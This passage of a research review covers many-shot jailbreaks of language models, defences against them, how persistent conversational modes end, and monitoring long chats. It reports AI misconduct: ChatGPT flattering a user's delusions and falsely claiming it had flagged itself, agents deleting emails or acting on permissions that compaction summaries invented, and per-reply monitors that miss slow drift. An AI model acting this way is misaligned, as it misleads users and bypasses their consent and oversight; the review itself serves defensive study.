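### Fine-tuning without changing the weights

A second explanation compares the examples to training data. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, argue that reading harmful exchanges changes the computation much as fine-tuning on them would. Their starting point is an identity from earlier work. Let a(x) be the output of attention at a token of the request on its own, a(C, x) the output when the examples *C* come first, and *W* the weights that the network applies next. Then, in its simplest form,

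W·a(C, x) = (W + ΔW)·a(x), where ΔW = W·[a(C, x) − a(x)]·a(x)ᵀ / |a(x)|²

At this step, a network with the examples in its context gives the same result as one without them whose weights differ slightly, by ΔW. The identity is exact, but it holds for any context, including harmless ones, so it can't show that ΔW resembles the weight change from training on harmful examples.

Chen and colleagues write the activations on the request as though the examples had caused a step of gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts weights in training. They assume this resemblance without proving it. Their formula also averages over the examples, and the average effect of many similar examples is no larger than the effect of one, so the formula doesn't explain why the attack gets stronger with more shots.

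Their observations are more persuasive than the derivation. They fitted a map of activations to ordinary harmful and harmless prompts, then tracked one harmful request as they placed 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 examples before it. In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, the activations at the final token moved gradually from the harmful region to the harmless one. They take this to mean that the model stops recognising the request as harmful. However, models refuse harmful prompts and answer harmless ones, so the movement could instead mean that the model still recognises the harm and is about to comply anyway. Inferring a persona should also move the activations gradually.

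### Losing sight of the request

The third explanation is that the model's attention to the request falls, so the request no longer triggers a refusal. In *Attention Slipping*, Hu, Chen and Ho (2025) measured how much attention four open models gave to a harmful request during several kinds of jailbreak, including many-shot, compared with when the request was sent alone. As the attacks became more successful, attention to the request fell.

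They then tried to reverse the effect by dividing the attention scores by a temperature *T* below 1 before turning them into weights. With a *T* of 0.5, a token that had three times the weight of another gets nine times the weight. On a collection of jailbreaks that had all succeeded, this lowered the success rate to an average of 51%, with a small loss of quality on ordinary requests. The collection combined many-shot prompts with other attacks, so the figure does not measure how well the method works on many-shot jailbreaking alone.

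The result also doesn't confirm the explanation. Hu and colleagues point out that sharper attention could settle on the attack text instead of the request, in which case the attack might fail because the model had lost track of its task. Lower attention could be a consequence of the switch, since a model that has already inferred a compliant character may have less need to attend to the request.

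### What the explanations predict

None of these studies spells out what its explanation implies about topics and order, but some predictions follow fairly directly.

| Explanation | Examples on varied topics | Order and recency |
|---|---|---|
| Inferring a persona | More effective, because a generally compliant speaker best explains them | No effect if the speaker stays the same |
| Implicit fine-tuning | More effective, as varied training data generalises better | Later examples may count more |
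| Weakened attention | Little advantage | Text that draws attention back to the request should help most |

Researchers have tested the predictions about topics most directly. Anil and colleagues gave Claude 2.0 examples from other harmful categories, then asked for replies in the deception category. Examples from a single other category did not work, while examples from all the others worked as well as the standard attack. Zhang and colleagues found that drawing eight text examples from eight categories instead of one raised GPT-5.4's rate from 26% to 42%. Using more categories in their test may also have made it more likely that one matched the request, whereas Anil and colleagues avoided this problem by excluding the matching category.

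These results favour the first two explanations over weakened attention. They also bear on whether the attack switches a mode. Examples on one subject can teach a model a narrow habit, but when varied examples change its behaviour on a subject that none of them covered, the model has adopted something broader, as the definition of a mode requires.

However, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* that the length of the context mattered more than the topic, variety or harmfulness of the examples. If that holds generally, some of the effect comes from a weakness of safety training in long contexts, and the model may not be inferring anything about the speaker.

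The order of the examples has been studied less. Anil and colleagues shuffled their examples, which averages out any effect of order. Zhang and colleagues spread the same examples over separate turns of a conversation and found that the success rate still rose with the number of examples. With eight examples, the rates in Qwen3-VL-8B were 4 to 6 percentage points lower than when all the examples came in one message, although Zhang and colleagues concluded that timing doesn't matter. They did not vary the order. The best evidence about position comes from a defence, described below.

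### Results for newer models

Published results for more recent models are hard to reconcile. With 32 ordinary examples, Chen and colleagues report success rates of about 10% for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with 64% for the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. Even with 256 examples, the rates were 11% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 12% for DeepSeek-V3. These results suggest that large commercial models had become much more resistant since 2024. But Zhang and colleagues report that 12 text examples raised the rate from 11% to 47% in the newer GPT-5.4 and from 19% to 51% in Gemini 3.5.

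The two sets of results can't be compared directly to show that the newer models are weaker, because Zhang and colleagues used altered examples, different test questions and a different way of judging the replies. The choice of judge alone can greatly change the measured success rate. In one test in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), repeating unchanged requests appeared to succeed 100% of the time when the judge checked only for refusal phrases, but 50% of the time when a language model assessed the answers. Neither set of results covers the leading models of late 2026 or shows how GPT-5.4 responds to hundreds of examples.

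### Training that flattens the slope

Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, challenged the finding that training moves only the intercept. They combined fine-tuning with input sanitisation, which removes from a user's message the special markers that separate the user's words from the assistant's. An invented dialogue then reaches the model as text quoted by the user instead of as a series of real turns.

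They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on about 4,000 examples. Some were attacks, with and without the standard markers, that ended in an appropriate reply. Others were ordinary conversations, and a few were number puzzles included to preserve in-context learning. They then tested the model on three sets of harmful requests and one set in which the examples showed the assistant insulting its users. The table shows the share of replies that one judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, rated appropriate. The prompts contained 28 shots for the third harmful set and 48 for the others.

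| Test set | No defence | Sanitisation | Fine-tuning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests 1 | 56% | 99% | 98% | 98% |
| Harmful requests 2 | 71% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Harmful requests 3 | 79% | 100% | 96% | 100% |
| Insults | 4% | 27% | 100% | 99% |

The second and third sets came from sources not used in training, so the model had learned more than the training questions. Fine-tuning also made the slope much flatter, and on three of the four sets the loss no longer fell as the number of shots increased.

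Ackerman and Panickssery think their results differ from the earlier study's because their training data included attacks without standard markers. The number of shots may also matter, since Anil and colleagues trained on attacks of up to ten shots and tested on up to 30, whereas Ackerman and Panickssery trained on up to 49 or 65 and tested on no more than 48. A flat slope at shot counts covered in training doesn't show what happens at higher counts. On the first set of harmful requests, the slope stayed negative, and Ackerman and Panickssery projected that the attack would begin to work again at around 256 shots, which would need about four times the model's context window.

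The fine-tuned model learned a new task from examples as well as the original model did, and it refused fewer harmless requests. This suggests that a model can learn to ignore harmful examples without losing its general ability to learn in context. Its style got worse, however, since the judges usually preferred the original model's replies in ordinary conversations. These results all come from one small model with a context window of about 8,000 tokens.

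Removing the markers (sanitisation) was enough to stop the attack in three of the four sets. This suggests that the model treats replies as evidence about its own character mainly when they appear to be its own, since the apparent speaker should matter little if the model copied any pattern in the text. Ackerman and Panickssery suggest another possibility, that such a small model could not make sense of the substitute labels. When Anil and colleagues changed the dialogue format for Claude 2.0, the intercept moved but the slope did not, and the model's representations of the new labels gradually came to resemble those of the standard ones.

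### One refusal placed last

Chen and colleagues' defence needs no training. Between the user's request and the model's reply, the software inserts one fixed exchange in which a user asks for something harmful and the assistant refuses. With 32 attack examples in the context, this cut the attack's success rate from 63.5% to 4.2% in Llama 3.1 8B, and from about 10% to 4–5% in GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. It remained effective with 256 examples in the four models they tested at that length.

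Some of the figures need caution. For Qwen2.5 7B without the defence, the paper reports a success rate of 39.5% with 32 examples in its main results but 22.0% in the experiment on longer contexts. The evaluation relied mainly on one automated judge, and the paper calls for tests against more adaptive attackers. Still, the drop for Llama is too large for these problems to explain easily.

They also moved the refusal to other positions in Llama's context. The last column of the table below gives the likelihood ratio for a refusing character against a compliant one that would produce each change in the success rate.

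| Position of the refusal | Success rate | Implied likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| No refusal | 63.5% | – |
| Before the attack examples | 58.0% | 1.3 |
| Among the attack examples | 42.5% | 2.4 |
| After the request | 4.2% | 40 |

A ratio of 40 is conceivable, since a character who has complied with everything would rarely refuse outright. But the same refusal has a ratio of only 1.3 when it comes at the start. The simple Bayesian account can't explain this difference, because in that account order doesn't matter. Allowing the speaker to change during the conversation could fix this, since recent evidence would then count for more.

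Recency may not be enough either. Zhang and colleagues placed eight safe examples after the harmful ones but before the request, and the success rate of text attacks on Qwen3-VL-8B fell only from 53% to 36%. The comparison is loose because the models and examples differ, but it suggests that text between the request and the reply has a special influence. Similarly, Anil and colleagues found that refusals at the start of a 205-shot prompt lowered the success rate on Claude 2.0 from 61% to 54%, while written warnings before and after the prompt lowered it to 2%.

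Chen and colleagues explain their defence as a safe update that pushes the activations on the request back to where they were. That can't be literally right, because attention only reaches earlier text. An exchange placed after the request can't change those activations, so it must act on the reply instead. A simpler explanation is that the refusal carries over into the reply, since refusing is the last thing the assistant appears to have done.

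The added exchange doesn't make the model refuse everything. With it, Llama's score on school mathematics problems went from 78.1 to 77.8, and the share of harmless but suspicious-looking requests that it refused went from 9.0% to 9.2%. But these were standard tests without the attack examples. Asking a harmless question after the same 32 examples would show whether a model under attack can still tell harmless requests from harmful ones.

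If one exchange can outweigh 32, the model's compliant mode seems to depend heavily on the text just before its reply, as we would expect if the model takes up its character afresh each time. But the refusal may override the mode for one reply without ending it, since the attack examples are still in the context and the defence adds the refusal to every request. To find out whether the mode has ended, a researcher would have to add the refusal once, leave it out of the following turns, and see whether the model goes back to complying.

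## How reliably a mode can be ended

A mode has ended only if the model behaves from then on as it would have if the mode had never appeared in the conversation. A refusal inserted just before the reply may suppress a mode for one turn without ending it. Users and developers can ask the model to stop, retract whatever triggered the mode, restate the system prompt, supply evidence, summarise the history or delete it. These methods differ mainly in how much of the old text they leave for the model to read.

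### A wrong answer that survives its retraction

Shnaidman compared most of these exits in one experiment, using seven open models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. The experiment used 500 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions, and 500 from MMLU-Pro, which has harder questions from many academic fields. This gives 14 combinations of model and benchmark.

For each question, Shnaidman picked one wrong option at random before testing any model. The user first suggests that this option might be right, then is "pretty sure", and finally calls it "definitely" correct. The model answers after each message. The user then tells the model to ignore the earlier preference and use only factual knowledge. Because each answer is a single letter, Shnaidman could read the probability of every option directly. The hysteresis gap is the wrong option's probability after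 this instruction minus its probability in a clean context.

For Qwen2.5-1.5B on TruthfulQA, the wrong option had a probability of 0.166 in a clean context, 0.897 under pressure and 0.665 after the user asked for a reset. The gap between the reset and clean values is 0.499. The last column of the table below shows how much of the rise under pressure the reset undid.

| Model and benchmark | Clean | Under pressure | After reset | Rise undone |
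|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, TruthfulQA | 0.166 | 0.897 | 0.665 | 32% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, MMLU-Pro | 0.091 | 0.925 | 0.726 | 24% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, TruthfulQA | 0.096 | 0.926 | 0.107 | 99% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU-Pro | 0.081 | 0.971 | 0.343 | 71% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, TruthfulQA | 0.076 | 0.933 | 0.113 | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, MMLU-Pro | 0.084 | 0.957 | 0.356 | 69% |
| Mistral-7B, TruthfulQA | 0.105 | 0.826 | 0.352 | 66% |
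| Mistral-7B, MMLU-Pro | 0.091 | 0.915 | 0.750 | 20% |

The same request worked almost perfectly in one case and hardly at all in another. The gap averaged 0.303 across all 14 cases. For every model, the gap was larger on MMLU-Pro than on TruthfulQA, perhaps because a model that is unsure of the right answer has a less definite answer to return to.

Several controls suggest that the pressure caused the gap. A neutral conversation of the same length left no gap (−0.007). The gap was 0.165 when an earlier message merely mentioned the wrong option, and 0.046 when it quoted the option as someone's unverified claim. In one model, Shnaidman also shuffled the answer letters after the pressure. The model kept choosing the wrong answer under its new letter and chose the old letter no more often than chance, so it was not just repeating the old letter.

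Shnaidman then compared eight exits and counted the cases in which each one restored clean behaviour.

| Exit | What remains of the pressure | Cases restored, of 14 |
|---|---|---|
| User asks for a reset | All of it | 2 |
| User admits the claim was wrong | All of it | 2 |
| System prompt warns against unsupported claims | All of it | 2 |
| User asks the model to verify its answer first | All of it | 3 |
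| Neutral summary replaces the history | No trace of the wrong claim | 11 |
| Restated question and facts replace the history | No trace of the wrong claim | 12 |
| Deletion, with a reset request added | Nothing | 14 |
| Deletion | Nothing | 14 |

A result counted as "restored" only if the average gap was within 0.025 of zero, accuracy was no more than one percentage point below the clean level, and three other measures met similar limits. A pass-or-fail count under such a strict standard makes the verbal exits look weaker than they were. Qwen2.5-7B failed on TruthfulQA with a gap of only 0.011, because its accuracy was 66.6% after the reset and 70.0% in a clean context. Llama-3.1-8B failed on the same benchmark because it overshot, giving the wrong option less probability than in a clean context. But a looser standard only raised the count for an ordinary reset from two to three, so the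 contrast with deletion doesn't depend on the threshold.

The neutral summary is also the same text for every question, so it isn't a summary in the usual sense. It states that some options came up and that no user claim counts as verified evidence, but it never mentions the wrong answer. Its three failures therefore can't be lingering effects of that answer. They probably show that the strict standard is sensitive to any change in the wording before a question.

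### Why deletion had to work

Deletion restored all 14 cases because the remaining prompt is identical to the clean prompt. The weights are also the same, and the model keeps nothing else between messages, so the gap has to be zero unless the software kept some hidden information. The result confirms that the effect comes from the text and whatever the network computes from it, but it doesn't show whether the model was copying its earlier answers, retrieving a stored representation or inferring afresh what the user wanted.

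Partial deletion is more informative because its result wasn't fixed in advance. In five cases with large gaps, Shnaidman deleted the pressuring messages one at a time and kept the final request for a reset. In these models, removing the strongest message only reduced the average gap from 0.462 to 0.408. Removing the two strongest reduced it to 0.278, and removing all of them reduced it to 0.001. About 60% of the gap therefore remained when the only pressure left was a tentative suggestion that the user had since withdrawn.

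The history also contained the model's own answers, many of them presumably wrong, and Shnaidman notes that the experiment can't separate their influence from that of the user's claims. Replacing the model's answers with neutral text while keeping the user's claims could separate the two.

Supplying evidence was the only remedy that worked well with the whole conversation history in place. When Shnaidman added a block of trusted evidence to the request for a reset, accuracy across the 14 cases rose from 0.368 to 0.929, and the share of questions on which the model chose the user's wrong option fell from 41.2% to 4.3%.

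But the evidence came from the benchmarks' own answers, so it largely gave the model the correct response. On MMLU-Pro, accuracy rose from 22% to 90%, although these models averaged 37% without pressure. A return to their normal performance would account for 15 of those 68 percentage points, and the other 53 came from information the models did not have. Shnaidman presents this as an upper limit on what evidence can do. The remedy is also for factual errors, and no comparable evidence would show a model that it should drop a style such as talking like a pirate.

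A preference for one wrong option is much narrower than a mode, and nobody checked whether the pressure changed answers to other questions. All seven models are small and well behind today's leading systems.

### How to ask a model to stop

In *Dead text or binding clause?* (Zhu, 2026), the user asks for a piece of code with several extra empty functions, then withdraws one of those requests. The model writes nothing until after the withdrawal, so its own replies can't explain why a withdrawn request still affects the code. With two requests for extra functions, Qwen3-8B still wrote the withdrawn function in 1.1% of cases. With five the rate was 23.8%, and with eight it was 40.3%. Sometimes the function appeared beside a comment claiming that it was gone.

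The user withdrew only one request, so when there were eight, the context still called for seven functions of the same kind. The rise may come from that general pattern as much as from the withdrawn sentence. Even so, the result suggests that it may be hard to switch off one part of a persona while keeping the rest.

Zhu found that the withdrawn function still appeared 23.3% of the time immediately after the withdrawal. This rate did not change detectably over the following turns, whereas the carryover from one refusal to an unrelated question fades within a few turns. Two more capable models, Qwen3-Max and Kimi K2.7 Code, never wrote the withdrawn function in about 600 tests each.

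The wording of the request to stop also matters. In a separate comparison, Qwen3-8B wrote the withdrawn function in 13.5% of cases when no sentence was added. A one-sentence note that the request no longer applied cut this to 8.7%, and a sentence saying what to do instead cut it to 4.7%. An irrelevant sentence of about the same length as the note made no difference.

Naming the unwanted behaviour can backfire. *StateWise* (Varshney and Yadav, 2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B on conversations in which users add, change and withdraw rules about format, such as writing in capitals or avoiding commas. The model followed withdrawn rules 13.0% of the time. When the software supplied an accurate list of the current rules, the rate was 14.8%. When the list also included the withdrawn rules under a heading telling the model not to follow them, the rate rose to 38.0%. Zhu's note shows that mentioning a withdrawal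 doesn't always do harm, but both studies support describing the wanted behaviour instead. "Answer in plain modern English" is probably a better way to end the pirate persona than "don't say 'Arr' any more", though neither study tested personas.

A model can also keep track of a withdrawal and ignore it. After Varshney and Yadav trained Llama to write out the current and withdrawn rules before each reply, it listed them exactly right on 92% of turns in conversations like those it was trained on, but the rate at which it followed withdrawn rules rose from 11.0% to 25.8%. A model's confirmation that the pirate game is over is therefore weak evidence that it will stop. They then trained the model on pairs of its own replies, teaching it to prefer one that obeyed the current rules over one that usually followed a withdrawn rule, and the rate fell to 4.2%. The training as a whole lowered the model's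 score on a general test of instruction following from 72.5% to 66.0%, though nearly all of that loss came before this last step.

A retraction can also undo more than the user withdrew. In *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, Park, Lim and Choi (2026) told ten open models to choose the candidate who had priority, or the highest scorer if nobody did. In half the cases, candidate B had both priority and the highest score. When the user withdrew the priority, B was still the right choice, yet accuracy fell from 100% to 46.7%. When the withdrawal did change the right answer, accuracy was 93.1%. The models seem to have treated the withdrawal of B's priority as a hint that B was wrong.

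This looks like the opposite of Shnaidman's result, where models kept an answer after its support was gone. The results may differ because Shnaidman's user asked the model to ignore a "preference" without naming the option, while the withdrawal in the other experiment named B. Both results fit a model that responds to how the conversation sounds rather than to which reasons still hold. Letting the models reason briefly before answering raised accuracy on the unchanged answers to 74.5%. In tests with five of the models, instructions to re-examine the remaining evidence added only 3.2 percentage points on average across four sets of tasks. Park and colleagues got much larger gains from training on each task, but little of the gain carried over to other tasks.

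There is less evidence on personas. *Modeling Complex Behaviors* (2026) switched image-capable models from one personality to its opposite during a conversation and gave them personality questionnaires. The models adopted the new personality, but usually more weakly than when it came first. A model told to be low in openness scored 1.0 on one questionnaire when this was its only personality and 2.3 when it had previously been high in openness. This is consistent with hysteresis, but a control with an unrelated earlier conversation would be needed to show that the old personality caused the difference.

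### The agent that stopped being Paul

A mode can also end when it should continue. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* began with an accident in February 2026, when David Fraile Navarro was studying an always-on personal agent called Paul, which ran on Claude Opus 4.5 and talked to its user through Discord. Between conversations, the software sent the agent scheduled messages, called heartbeats, to make it check whether anything needed doing. After a series of heartbeats, the user sent an ordinary greeting. The agent replied as if Paul were someone else and denied that it could send messages on Discord. When the user pointed out that they were reading its reply on Discord, the agent went back to chatting normally.

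The agent lost its Paul persona because the software sent the persona prompt when a session began but left it out whenever the session resumed. In one logged session, the system prompt shrank from 44,654 characters to 27,478 on the second turn, while the conversation history stayed intact. The remaining text was the general prompt of the underlying software, whose own assistant is Claude. Fraile Navarro had first suspected that the repetitive heartbeats gradually displaced the persona, as carryover might predict. But with Paul's system prompt in place, the agent never failed in 46 tests, even when the original conversation was replayed word for word.

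He then ran sessions with 1, 3, 7 or 15 heartbeats before the user sent a greeting. A session counted as a failure if the agent sent the user a heartbeat acknowledgement, did not recognise that it was on Discord, or treated Paul as someone else. 37 of 40 sessions failed when the software dropped the persona prompt, and none of 20 failed when it sent the prompt on every turn.

With more heartbeats, the agents failed differently but not more often. All ten sessions with a single heartbeat failed, as did ten, seven and ten out of ten at the three longer lengths. After one heartbeat, half the agents answered the greeting with only the acknowledgement code, and after 15 none did. In the longer sessions, agents more often gave articulate replies about Paul in the third person.

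Losing the prompt did not always end the persona. In a follow-up, the agent talked with a human, speaking at length in Paul's character, before the software dropped the prompt. In 20 sessions it never treated Paul as someone else, so the conversation history was evidently enough to maintain the persona for at least a turn. This conversation involved a human and contained much more of Paul than a heartbeat does, and we can't tell from this experiment which difference mattered. Testing an automated exchange written in Paul's voice would separate the two.

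Restoring the prompt brought Paul back in all 10 sessions. In another test, the researcher removed and restored the prompt within the same conversation, and the agent switched back to speaking as Paul in all five sessions. This prompt worked far more reliably than Shnaidman's system prompt, but the two had different purposes. Paul's prompt described the character in detail, and nothing in the conversation contradicted it. Shnaidman's prompt only warned against unsupported claims, and the conversation still contained the user's insistence and the model's own answers.

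User corrections worked much less reliably than the original incident suggested. The same objection about Discord restored ordinary conversation in only 13 of the 37 failed sessions. Some agents treated the objection as part of a conversation between the user and Paul that didn't involve them.

A correction could appear to work even though the agent no longer identified as Paul. In a later experiment, the researcher waited until agents were chatting normally again and asked, "who am I talking to right now?" Only 1 of 18 recovered agents still spoke as Paul, compared with 17 of 17 controls that had kept the prompt. The other recovered agents called themselves Claude, and some added that Paul was the bot's name. In another test, the greeting left out Paul's name. None of the ten agents then showed visible confusion, but all ten identified themselves as Claude when asked.

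The researcher revised the scoring scheme behind the figures of 1 and 17 after the coders disagreed about replies that mentioned both names. The original scheme gave 0 of 18 and 15 of 17, so the revision makes little difference. A more serious limit is that the question measures only what an agent calls itself. An agent that answers "Claude" might still have Paul's humour and habits, and testing for those would show how much of the mode had gone. The experiments also cover only one model and one software system.

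### What a summary loses and what it adds

Replacing the history with a summary worked well for Shnaidman, who wrote the summary and knew what to leave out. In practice a model usually writes the summary, often when the conversation is about to outgrow the context window, a step programmers call compaction.

A summary that drops an unwanted persona can also drop the user's other instructions. *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a user asked an agent to suggest emails to delete but not to delete any until told. The agent obeyed in all 100 sessions until the software compacted the history into a summary, and then deleted emails without permission in 30 of them. In 28 of those 30, the summary had left out the instruction. Repeating the instruction straight after compaction only partly restored the earlier behaviour, reducing the number of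 sessions with unauthorised deletions to 13.

Wang and colleagues inserted standing instructions into conversations and found that summaries kept only 17% of them across several models and kinds of conversation, though less was lost from shorter histories. A separate program that extracted the instructions and attached them to the summary kept over 90%. Such a program would also need to recognise which instructions the user had withdrawn, or it could preserve a mode the user was trying to leave.

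Summaries can also add instructions. In *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, Chu (2026) examined the notes two small open models wrote for themselves before compaction. In one set of tests, 0.1% of one model's summaries and 1.3% of the other's stated a permission that the record did not support. In 18 of the 42 such cases across the main tests, someone had given approval and then withdrawn it. In one example, the approver withdrew consent to a renaming, but the summary still listed it as approved with a condition. The agent that continued from the summary went ahead with the renaming in two of four runs, and in none after Chu replaced that sentence with neutral filler.

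The same replacement reduced unauthorised actions from 24 of 120 runs to 7 across two sets of reruns, and from 17 of 48 to 11 in a later set. Chu pooled the first two sets only after seeing the results, so they are only suggestive. But they show how a withdrawn cause could persist after the conversation that contained it is deleted, because the summary carries it into the new context. *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026) adds that a summary restates the work in a different voice, which can change what seems settled and how cautious an agent is.

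A milder option than deleting the whole history is to keep all the user's messages and shorten only the model's replies. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* tested this on real conversations with four models, including GPT-5.2, and found that replacing each earlier reply with a one-sentence summary often gave answers as good as or better than those with the full history. Deleting the whole history made the answers clearly worse, although 36.4% of later messages could be answered without it.

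The same researchers estimated that an earlier reply had contaminated about 14% of GPT-5.2's answers. In one conversation, the user asked for code that plotted data with one method and later asked for a different method, but the new code kept a setting from the old one. When the researchers replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length and regenerated 96 contaminated answers, none of the new answers was contaminated. Some might have been free of contamination on a second attempt anyway, so a fair comparison would also regenerate them with the original replies in place.

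Shortening the replies should help most when the model's own words keep the mode going, as when a chatbot has slipped into an overly intimate tone. It would help less with Shnaidman's questions, because the wrong claim is in the user's messages.

### What makes a mode easy or hard to leave

Shnaidman's wrong answers continued after an explicit retraction, while Paul could disappear after a single automated message, even though both histories were still in the context. This is likely because Claude had a stronger default to return to. Its own identity comes from training, and the remaining system prompt supported it, whereas a small model facing a difficult question has no comparably strong answer to fall back on. If this is right, returning to the default Assistant should be easier than restoring an assigned character after a lapse. The information broker that became an ordinary assistant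 after a few ordinary questions fits this pattern, but no study has compared the two directions using the same methods of ending a mode.

A mode is harder to leave when text in the conversation still supports it, such as a mild version of the original claim or several similar requests still in force. More capable models seem to leave a mode more easily, at least when the user withdraws an explicit rule. That is weak evidence about how easily they leave modes that nobody asked for, since the user then has no particular instruction to withdraw.

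For a user who wants to keep the history, every remedy has a price:

| Remedy | What the user keeps | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the behaviour wanted instead | Everything | May leave a residue, especially in small models |
| Repeat the system prompt on every turn | Everything | Takes up context, and only helps if the prompt describes the behaviour wanted |
| Supply trusted evidence | Everything | Someone has to find and check it, and it only settles questions of fact |
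| Cap the activations or insert a refusal before each reply | Everything | Has to continue on every turn, and capping needs access to the network |
| Edit or remove the turns that caused the mode | Most of the conversation | Someone has to find all of them |
| Shorten the model's replies | All the user's messages | Loses details that later questions may refer to |
| Rewrite the current requirements as one specification | The requirements | Loses the discussion behind them |
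| Summarise everything | The main task | Can lose standing instructions or add false ones |
| Start again | Nothing | The user has to supply the background again |

Rewriting the requirements was the most effective remedy in Zhu's experiments. With it, Qwen3-8B never produced the withdrawn function in 378 usable replies. However, 6.0% of all its replies were too badly formatted to run, compared with 0.2% without the rewriting, and its overall score fell slightly. For ordinary users, editing earlier turns may be the best compromise. *Mutable Transcripts* (2026) proposes a chat interface in which people can correct, remove or reword parts of the history, so they can fix one bad exchange without abandoning the rest.

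Users can check any of these exits with a rough version of Shnaidman's measurement. They can ask the model the same question in the repaired conversation and in a new one that has the same background but never included the mode. Replies vary by chance, so the comparison needs repeating a few times and with different questions. If answers in the repaired conversation keep leaning towards the old mode, the mode hasn't fully ended.

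## Monitoring long conversations for a change of mode

A user who suspects that a conversation has changed can check by comparing it with a fresh one. A provider with hundreds of millions of users needs software to detect the change. The simplest approach is to check each message and reply separately, but this can miss a mode, because a mode is a pattern across many replies, each of which may look acceptable.

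A check that compares each reply with the one before can miss a slow change. Suppose a classifier scores flattery from 0 to 10 and raises an alarm when the score jumps by a full point between replies. A chatbot whose score rises by 0.2 per turn never sets off the alarm, even though its score has risen by six points after thirty turns.

Signs that mean little in one reply can also mean a great deal together. Suppose a classifier for excessive agreement flags 50% of replies in ordinary conversations and 85% of replies in a sycophantic mode. A single flag raises the odds of the mode by a factor of only 0.85/0.50, or 1.7. If the classifier flags 17 of 20 replies, and each flag is independent of the others once the mode is fixed, the factor is

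(0.85/0.50)¹⁷ × (0.15/0.50)³ ≈ 220

A system that judges each reply separately and then discards the result never gets beyond 1.7.

### A million words with ChatGPT

In May 2025 Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old with no history of mental illness, came to believe that he had discovered a new kind of mathematics and that the fate of the world was in his hands. ChatGPT encouraged him for nearly a month. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, later analysed the transcripts with Brooks's permission. They contain over a million words, according to *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025).

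Adler ran some of the conversation through open-source classifiers that OpenAI had developed with MIT, according to Landymore's *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis*. In one sample of 200 messages, the classifiers marked more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages as showing "unwavering agreement" and more than 90% as affirming that the user was unique. *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT's delusional spirals* notes that OpenAI had not committed to using these tools, and it is unclear whether it was running any such classifiers on Brooks's conversation at the time.

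So the individual messages did contain a signal, but apparently no system counted the flags and acted on the total. The figures don't show how well such a system would work, because that depends on how often the same classifiers flag ordinary conversations, where agreeing with the user is also common. Nor can a single sample show when ChatGPT's behaviour changed, or whether it changed at all. It may have been this agreeable from the first message, with only the subject becoming more dangerous.

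The case also shows why a chatbot can't monitor itself. When Brooks realised what had happened and asked ChatGPT to report itself, it said it had submitted "multiple critical flags" and that people at OpenAI would review the session. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT can't start a human review or see whether automatic systems have flagged a conversation. Amanda Askell, who works on Claude's behaviour at Anthropic, said of Brooks's case that chatbots in long conversations can have trouble recognising that they have wandered into absurd territory (Longreads, 2025). A model in a mode judges the conversation from a context full of text in that mode, so a separate system should do the monitoring.

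### What providers have changed

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might point to a suicide hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but give an answer that goes against the safeguards after many messages. Since the weights stay fixed, it must be the training's effect in that context that degrades. The statement gave no figures for how often this happens or after how many turns.

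OpenAI had ChatGPT suggest breaks during very long sessions. The Decoder later reported OpenAI's claim that an updated GPT-5 was more than 95% reliable in longer and more challenging conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) described training for risks that emerge over time. The company trained ChatGPT to recognize when earlier signs of distress change the meaning of a request that looks ordinary. In OpenAI's tests of long conversations, safe responses improved by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16% in cases of harm to others.

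These percentages are hard to interpret without the starting points. A rise from 40% to 60% is an improvement of 50%, and so is a rise from 60% to 90%, but the first leaves four times as many failures. OpenAI also designed the test cases itself. 404 Media's *Researchers Simulated a Delusional User to Test Chatbot Safety* describes an outside test, in which researchers at City University of New York and King's College London invented a user with symptoms of psychosis. Grok and Gemini encouraged the user's delusions, while Claude and the newer of the ChatGPT models responded more cautiously.

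The May update also introduced safety summaries, short notes about earlier warning signs. A separate model writes them, and ChatGPT can consult them in later conversations. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time and uses them only for serious safety concerns. The summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy in more than 4,000 evaluations. The lower accuracy score matters because a false statement in a summary can affect a new conversation that contains nothing to contradict it. The work covers suicide, self-harm and harm to others, so it might not cover a user like Brooks, who believed he had made a great discovery.

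OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that when a model works alone for hours or days, a series of steps can lead to an outcome nobody would approve, even if each step looks acceptable. OpenAI paused internal use of one such model and added a monitor that reviews everything the model has done so far and can stop the session until the user has looked at it. When OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier incidents, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the missed ones to be of low severity. Monitoring a conversation with a distressed user is harder, because the user the monitor would alert may no longer see a problem.

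### Reading the persona at each turn

A transcript classifier needs only the text, so outsiders such as Adler can use it. Someone with access to the network can instead project the activations behind each reply onto a persona vector or the Assistant Axis and plot the result turn by turn. This might reveal a change before it is obvious in the text.

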